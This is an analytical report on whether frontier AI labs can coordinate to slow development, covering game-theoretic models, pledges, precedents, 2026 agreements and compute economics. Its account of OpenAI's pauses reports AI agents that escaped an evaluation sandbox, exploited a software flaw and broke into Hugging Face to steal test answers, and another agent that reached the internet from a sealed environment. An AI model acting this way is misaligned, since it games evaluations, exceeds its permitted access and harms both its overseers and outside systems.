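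Actions that require sacrifice are harder to fake than statements. Over several months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

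Rivals can't check all of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run it delayed in November. The writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned a delay in its S-1, where a false statement carries legal risk.

A lab's small sacrifices are also weak evidence that it would make large ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of recursive self-improvement and dangerous capability levels. Six 14-day waits would then add up to 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law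 to require.

Amodei thinks a good example can also change what rivals want. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the assurance game, this would raise the payoff of holding back. The evidence is Amodei's own testimony, however. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic leads other labs to race faster as well as to copy its safety practices.

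### When the same labs meet again

Even labs in a true prisoner's dilemma can keep cooperating if they face the same choice repeatedly. In the earlier dilemma, each lab gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lab that races alone gets 5. If each lab holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round, a lab that cheats gains 5 − 3 = 2 once and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every round after that.

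Let δ be the weight a lab gives to the next round compared with the current one. If δ is 0.8, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.8 when it comes a round later and 0.64 when it comes two rounds later. All the later losses together are worth 2 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating doesn't pay if this is at least 2, so cooperation can last when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The weight a lab gives the next round depends partly on whether there will be one. If one lab gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up, its rivals can no longer punish it for cheating. Suppose a lab would give the next round a weight of 0.9 if it were sure the race would go on, and q is the chance in each round that some lab gains a decisive lead. The weight is then 0.9 × (1 − q).

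| Chance of a decisive lead in each round | Weight on the next round | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.72 | Yes |
| 40% | 0.54 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.45 | No |

This calculation assumes that a lab is equally likely to pull away whether or not anybody cheats. In practice, a lab is more likely to pull away if it races while the others wait. If q is instead the chance that one round of cheating gives the cheater a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later round, the condition is the same, so cooperation still fails once q exceeds about 44%.

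A round lasts as long as it takes the other labs to notice cheating and respond, so fast detection makes cooperation easier. Suppose each month of secret racing brings a 15% chance of a decisive lead. If rivals catch the cheater within a month, the weight on future rounds can be as high as 0.85. If they take six months, the chance of a decisive lead rises to 62% and the weight can be at most 0.38.

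Cooperation also depends on not knowing which round will be the last. If both labs knew a round was the last, they would race because nobody could punish them later. They would therefore have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. A lab that expects its next model to start full recursive self-improvement may think the last round has already begun.

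The threat to race forever may not be believable either, since carrying it out would endanger the lab that made it. A lab could threaten something milder, such as racing for a few months, but then the cheater would lose less and cooperation would need a higher δ.

### Promises that depend on what others do

A lab that would hold back only if its rivals did too can say so in advance. The main example is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company's research institute in June 2026. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were systems to verify it. Labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark admit that a training run is far easier to hide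 than a missile silo, and that a lab that carried on in secret could take the lead.

The writer of Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will always refuse. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the proposal as an extremely complex arms control process. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days earlier. The timing invites suspicion, but a company can benefit from a promise and still keep it. The vague terms are a bigger problem. Anthropic said what it expected to do but did not specify the other labs, the length of a pause or the evidence it would accept.

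A conditional promise costs nothing until others meet the condition. Rivals have reason to believe it if:

- the condition is achievable and everyone can see when it has come about;
- the promise specifies what the lab will do and for how long;
- the lab will still want to keep its word when the time comes, or will pay heavily for breaking it.

Suppose a lab promises to hold back if its rivals do. In an assurance game, the lab prefers to hold back when it sees its rivals doing so, so it will keep the promise without the threat of a penalty. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, it would rather break the promise, so a penalty is needed to make it comply. Such a promise is empty if no possible event would satisfy its condition, or if the lab that made it is the only judge of whether the condition holds.

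A lab's promise of restraint also does little to reassure rivals if the lab can withdraw it at will. Anthropic had already dropped its earlier pledge to pause, and one of its board members defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that companies can adapt a voluntary framework much more easily than legislators can change a law. He values this flexibility because early rules often miss the largest risks, but it also gives a lab that is deciding whether to trust a rival's promise a reason to prefer a law.

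Conditions that require every rival to join are hard to meet. Suppose a lab has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of joining. All four would join 41% of the time, and at least three would join 82% of the time. A lab that promised to hold back once three rivals had joined would be twice as likely to have to do so as one that waited for all four, though a rival that didn't join might then overtake the rest.

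If every lab waits for the others to slow down first, none will. The labs can avoid this by agreeing to slow down on the same date, or as soon as enough of them have signed the agreement.

### A pledge for researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the same idea to individual employees. Each signer would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed. The proposal leaves N and K open until lab staff have been surveyed. Its provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

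A website would confirm where each signer worked and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, it would publish how many had signed at each lab, without naming the labs. Researchers could see support growing without revealing their identities, and would have time to prepare as the total approached the threshold.

The design guards against the worst outcome in the assurance game, where somebody holds back alone. If N is 200, nobody has to stop work until 200 people at every lab have promised to do the same. Some might still back out at that point, but their names would be public, so their colleagues would know.

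Signers would risk their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B work visas would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost theirs. Researchers in China might face consequences beyond losing their jobs. The organizers would also have to verify employment without alerting employers, and according to the proposal there is probably no risk-free way to do this. If N signatures were required from every lab, too few at DeepSeek would release everyone at OpenAI. If the weaker labs were dropped from the requirement, they could catch up during a long stoppage, since one commenter estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader.

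The pledge may also become less effective over time. Researchers can slow a lab down only while it needs them, and AI agents are taking over a growing share of the work. The proposal's defender agreed that researchers may not have this influence for much longer. But even a pledge that never took effect could be informative. Large totals would show that many researchers would make a personal sacrifice to slow AI, while small totals would weaken the argument for letting the industry regulate itself.

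### Earlier cases of restraint

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might infect people. Seven months later, scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

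Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with helping to keep research from outpacing the understanding of its risks, but adds that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves as scientists do. The biologists risked losing credit for a discovery, but they had no customers to lose or data centers to pay for. They also formed a small community, mostly in the United States, and depended on funders who could enforce the rules. Even so, the pause did not stop the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for a short delay while labs agree on precautions than for a lasting cap on development.

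A newer case inspired the researchers' pledge. Synthetic biologists agreed to stop working toward mirror life, which would consist of organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize such organisms. The scientists gave up work they had pioneered, as the pledge would ask AI researchers to do. But nobody was close to creating a mirror organism, let alone selling one, so the biologists had much less to give up than AI researchers do.

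A company with a strong interest in avoiding a disaster can still cause one because it underestimates the risk. According to Homeland Security Newswire, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Cutting corners also hurt Boeing badly, since regulators later grounded the plane for 20 months.

Favaro and Clark point to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify restraint in a complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Much like embedded evaluators, inspectors from each country were stationed outside a missile plant in the other, so neither side had to take the other's word. However, the inspectors were looking for large physical objects, and the treaty involved only two parties. The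 two governments had also spent decades building the institutions and trust that the treaty relied on, which Favaro and Clark say AI developers don't have time to do. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

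## What the labs have said, done and agreed so far

Optimists about restraint expect public statements to build enough trust for labs to make promises to one another, while pessimists expect labs to promise only what requires little sacrifice. The events of 2026 are a first test of both views, but much depends on the kind of commitment. People who sign a statement don't have to do anything afterward. A lab can also act alone or exchange promises with its rivals, but only a law or contract creates a duty that a regulator or court can enforce.

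### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, with some help from outsiders, and to protect unreleased models from theft. That month Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety standards but cannot punish its members.

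The companies reported on their own progress. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* summarizes the account OpenAI wrote for Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below certain thresholds. Of the labs' mutual promises so far, this comes closest to restraint, but each company sets its own thresholds.

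Twelve companies published frameworks after the summit, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. Their scores rate what the companies promised and don't show whether they kept those promises. OpenAI reported on its own conduct in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

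### The July escape and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's framework faced a much harder test in the summer of 2026. On July 21, the company disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. The agents found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the evaluation, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

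On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. One reason was the escape. Another was preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model that played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if a model reached that level, until it had specified adequate safeguards.

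Whether OpenAI kept the promise is debatable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk. If so, OpenAI fell short of the promised halt, because smaller training runs and other research continued. But OpenAI wrote only that Astra might have reached that level, in which case it did more than it had promised. The same day, however, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

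The company also adopted a rule for pausing individual runs. Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its 186-page risk report made a pause of its own unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In an assurance game, a lab that sees its rival hold back should want to do the same, so this episode is evidence against the optimists. The evidence is weak, though, because Anthropic may have believed that its models were under better control. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. By that definition, two labs don't have to stop at the same time.

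OpenAI paused training again on September 20. One of its AI agent systems had reached the internet from a training environment that should have been sealed and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on October 1, without access to the live internet. It plans to keep that restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't explain what those safeguards would be.

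At the end of September, OpenAI also canceled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The law firm TLT (2026) attributes the cancellation to alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as OpenAI intended.

OpenAI took all these steps alone. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and each followed a security failure that had embarrassed the company. They show that a leading lab will stop some of its work after an accident, but give little evidence of whether it would do so as a precaution.

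### The staff statement

Employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They asked only for the tools needed to slow down, so the statement does not commit them or their employers to anything.

By the end of the first day it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Support varied a lot between labs. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

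| Lab | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Many Meta employees also signed, including its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. SpaceXAI was notably absent. The shares understate support among senior people, since Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

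The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would rather the labs design the tools themselves before the government steps in.

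### Four leaders in nine hours

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

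These three replies were statements. In the same essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. This was an action by one lab, and the company has kept the commitment. Musk suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release.

Meta was the exception. Fladgate reports that Zuckerberg thought labs already had strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination.

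The day's events support part of Grace's argument, because the four leaders she had named publicly endorsed the same proposal within hours, without negotiating. On September 23 Altman went further and told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. But endorsing a plan in general terms is easier than agreeing on specifics, and by early December the four had not announced any shared limit on how fast their models may improve.

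### Why they don't simply stop

The most common objection to the calls for a slowdown is that they come from people who run the companies that would have to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, raised it on September 12, when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

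People who favor restraint have made a friendlier version of the demand. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which they would negotiate among themselves and third parties would verify. The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace laws.

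The signatories had already answered this objection in the staff statement, saying that competition keeps any one lab from slowing down alone. Experts told Nolan that the labs therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds everyone to the same rules. Most signatories also have no power to stop anything, because they are employees. The objection applies more strongly to Amodei, who does have that power.

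Altman conceded part of the point in his answer. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports him saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He expects progress to remain rapid but thinks "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Three days before Sacks's post, OpenAI had already said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that it would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, also promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

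Sacks's test can't distinguish a cynical lab from a sincere one, because even a sincere lab may have reason not to slow down alone. But the labs' reply is weaker against more modest demands, since OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay show that a lab can hold back for weeks without collapsing. The reply also doesn't explain why the labs haven't agreed on limits with one another, although competition law may be part of the reason.

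### A standards authority without a government

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

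According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays that report, the authority would have four main tasks under the plan. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made, and accredit auditors. The third task responds to a weakness of the 2023 and 2024 commitments, which left each company to decide what counted as keeping them.

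The working group has considered former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for a leading post and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser. It had not approached everyone on its list. If Barnes took part, the authority would need rules on conflicts of interest, because METR evaluates labs and the authority would decide which evaluators qualify.

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李 adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three labs to reach a consensus among themselves before the government got further involved.

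Losing federal oversight matters because the labs based their plan on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, but its power comes from federal law, which requires most brokers to belong. A lab that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could leave, unless customers or legislators came to insist on membership. The labs have not said what powers the authority would have.

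Membership is also undecided. The working group does not expect the first assessments to include Meta or the many developers of open models, though it might include them later if their models become capable enough. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new body would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create institutions in response to public worry.

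In early December the authority still appeared to be a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but none of the three companies seems to have confirmed it.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The six leaders were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

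The companies promised one another four layers of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

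Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning the four steps into law might later make sense. For now the accord carries no penalties, and its text leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out.

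Critics thought the labs had given up nothing in the accord. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every frontier lab already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. It also contrasts the accord with the labs' public demands that month, which included binding federal oversight. It suggests that the labs hope to write rules they already meet and then have Congress impose them on smaller competitors.

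The part about giving up nothing is hard to dispute on speed, since no clause limits how fast a company may develop models. That probably explains how Zuckerberg could sign two weeks after rejecting coordinated pacing. The regular meetings might be more useful than the four layers, because they give the labs a place to discuss standards that the government has openly approved.

### The Paris call

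The next mutual promise came on November 9, after a meeting organized by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, and the US Treasury secretary attended, but none of the three countries signed.

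Developers of advanced models made more specific promises in Paris than at the White House. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they undertook to:

- inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them;
- set up ways to interrupt a model's operation;
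- strengthen internal oversight.

The labs and governments also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. This would make it clearly easier for outsiders to compare labs than separate reports in which each company chooses what to measure. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The French presidency specified no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed. The call remains open to new signatories.

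Putting the commitments side by side shows how much the membership varies:

| Lab | Staff statement, July | Leader backed pacing, September | Planning the Standards Authority | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company endorsed it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Company endorsed it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Staff signed | Yes | Yes | Yes, through Google | No |
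| Meta | Staff signed | No | No | Yes | No |
| SpaceXAI | Conspicuously absent | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only the White House accord includes all five labs, and it adds little to what they were already doing. This is roughly what pessimists would predict. But the accord shows that a presidential invitation can bring in companies that the other labs could not recruit. That supports those signatories of the staff statement who wanted government involvement.

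### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| Date | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
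| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these dates had arrived by early December, so it is too early to know whether the companies will keep these promises. They are the easiest of the 2026 promises to check, because whether a company has an auditor on January 1 is a yes-or-no question. According to Reuters, the controls should monitor models' alignment and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind led to OpenAI's pauses.

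The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. If AI Central is right about what the labs already do, most of them could meet the December deadlines by renaming existing teams and contracts. The minimum standards due in January might require more, but the companies will write those themselves.

The next day, the major AI companies gathered in Britain again, where King Charles III presented principles for the "responsible development" of AI. The principles grew out of a September meeting with him, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026).

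### Duties that somebody can enforce

Labs have some legal duties, but most concern transparency. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires frontier labs to have a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI wrote a separate document explaining how its practices match both laws' requirements. A promise in a policy required by these laws may therefore carry more legal weight than a promise in an essay.

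Neither law sets a pace for development. The sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework, which suggests they didn't think their own legislation was enough.

Existing law may also apply to the labs' statements and omissions. At the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they contain their models and what they disclose.

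The government has been able to make labs delay releases. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Both companies could continue their research in the meantime.

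### Slower work and new releases

No lab is known to have slowed down because of an agreement with another lab. OpenAI paused because of its own accidents and framework. Anthropic decided on its own to delay its next model's pre-training. The US government imposed the summer's release delays. Neither the accord nor the Paris call limits the speed of development, so neither could have slowed it directly.

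The labs may still have influenced one another. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators after Anthropic did, and Anthropic announced its delay eleven weeks after Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei. Optimists hope for this kind of step-by-step imitation, though a company under public pressure might have done the same without a rival's example.

The labs did not obviously slow their releases after September. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 were available by July. By October Google's customers were using Gemini 4 Argon heavily, and on November 9 Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2. Despite the canceled release, OpenAI had a version of Astra on the market by November. All three leading labs therefore released major new models within about two months of their leaders endorsing pacing.

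Release dates are a slow and imprecise measure, however. Labs probably did much of the work on their autumn models before September 12. Altman promised only that OpenAI would move more slowly than it otherwise could, and nobody outside the company knows what its schedule would have been. Anthropic's six-week delay affects a model that had not yet begun pre-training, so customers would not notice the delay until 2027.

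## How the demand for compute changes the cost of restraint

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, yet each company's revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

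A lab earns money from models it has already trained, so most of the cost of a training pause comes months later, when its next model is late. Growing demand for compute raises that cost in some ways and lowers it in others.

### Contracts, revenue and investors

Labs have to book much of their computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. They then need revenue to grow on schedule. The Anthropic figures below come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

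| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, Q3 2026 | $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Commitments, mostly for compute | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | About $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months |
| Cash and similar assets, end of September | Over $130 billion | $131.8 billion |
| Stock market listing | Not before 2027 | November 19, 2026 |

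OpenAI's numbers are less certain because it doesn't publish accounts. The Financial Times put OpenAI's quarterly loss at about $13.5 billion, and PitchBook (2026) counted $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations earlier in the year.

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion over a year, slightly less than it owes under its contracts in the next 12 months, so its revenue has to grow just to cover those bills. OpenAI depends on growth even more. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), it expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even with the $105 billion of revenue it has forecast for 2027. At the end of November its revenue was running at $50 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level while spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would burn about $95 billion in 2027. PitchBook calls this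 mismatch between fixed obligations and uncertain revenue manageable when growth accelerates and "existential when it does not".

Anthropic and OpenAI could both still afford a delay of a few months. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, plus $26 billion from a private sale of shares to Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet and four other companies. With the cash it already had, that is more than three times what it owes in the next year. OpenAI had enough cash for about three years at its expected burn rate, but for less than a year and a half if its revenue stalled. A slowdown of several years would be much harder for either company to finance.

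Investors might also object to a slowdown. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment". He said the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because Anthropic's growth looked stronger and OpenAI risked a lower valuation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*.

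Anthropic went public but gave its new shareholders little power. Its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote, and an independent trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure that models were safe and said that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders who dislike a slowdown can't vote it down, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay employees in stock.

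A slowdown could also hurt people who have never bought shares in a lab. In October, 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies (Bianco, *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, 2026). That figure overstates how much the market depends on AI, because the list includes eight utilities and many companies that also have other businesses. But in early November the index's technology sector had its biggest one-day fall in over six years, as investors worried that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would slow data center spending (CNA, *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon*, 2026). Politicians might hesitate to back any slowdown that could cause a similar fall. A limit on training that left chip orders unchanged would probably frighten investors less than a limit on data center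 construction.

### When customers are waiting for chips

A shortage of compute can also make restraint cheaper. If customers want more than a lab can serve, the lab can earn money by moving chips from training to serving them. This is an inference from the labs' accounts rather than a published finding, and the amounts in the example below are invented.

Suppose a lab pays $1 billion a month for compute under contracts it can't cancel. It uses 30% to serve customers and 70% for research and training, roughly the split at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Each dollar of compute used for customers brings in $6 of revenue (Anthropic's ratio was at least 6.7), for a total of $1.8 billion a month. The lab then moves a fifth of all its compute, worth $200 million a month, from research and training to serving customers.

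Suppose there is a shortage, and customers would buy twice as much as the lab can serve at today's prices. The lab can then sell everything the extra chips produce, so its revenue rises by $1.2 billion a month while its compute bill stays the same.

In a glut, customers already have all they want at today's prices, so the lab has to cut its prices to sell two-thirds more. The result depends on the price elasticity of use. At an elasticity of 1.2, the lab has to lower its prices by about 35%, and revenue rises by only $160 million. At 0.7, it has to lower them by about 52%, and revenue falls by $350 million. In that case the lab would do better to rent the chips to somebody else, which would bring in $120 million if market rents are 40% below what the lab pays.

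| Market | Best use of the freed chips | Extra revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage | Serve waiting customers | $1.2 billion |
| Glut, elasticity of 1.2 | Cut prices and serve more use | $160 million |
| Glut, elasticity of 0.7 | Rent the chips out | $120 million |

One lab could gain more than this by taking customers from its rivals, but in a glut the rivals have spare chips too and can match its prices.

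Moving chips to customers is very profitable in a shortage, but Anthropic still kept most of its compute for its own use when it was short in the first half of 2026. One reason may be that additional customers are worth less than the average one, and the company probably also expected research to earn more in the long run. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that over 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a lab that stops improving its models can't expect to keep its customers for long.

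Suppose the lab in the example moves its chips during a shortage, but a rival keeps training and releases a better model. Each month, a tenth of the remaining demand for the first lab's models goes elsewhere. After two months, the lab no longer has enough customers to use all the chips it moved. After seven months, it sells less than it did before the move.

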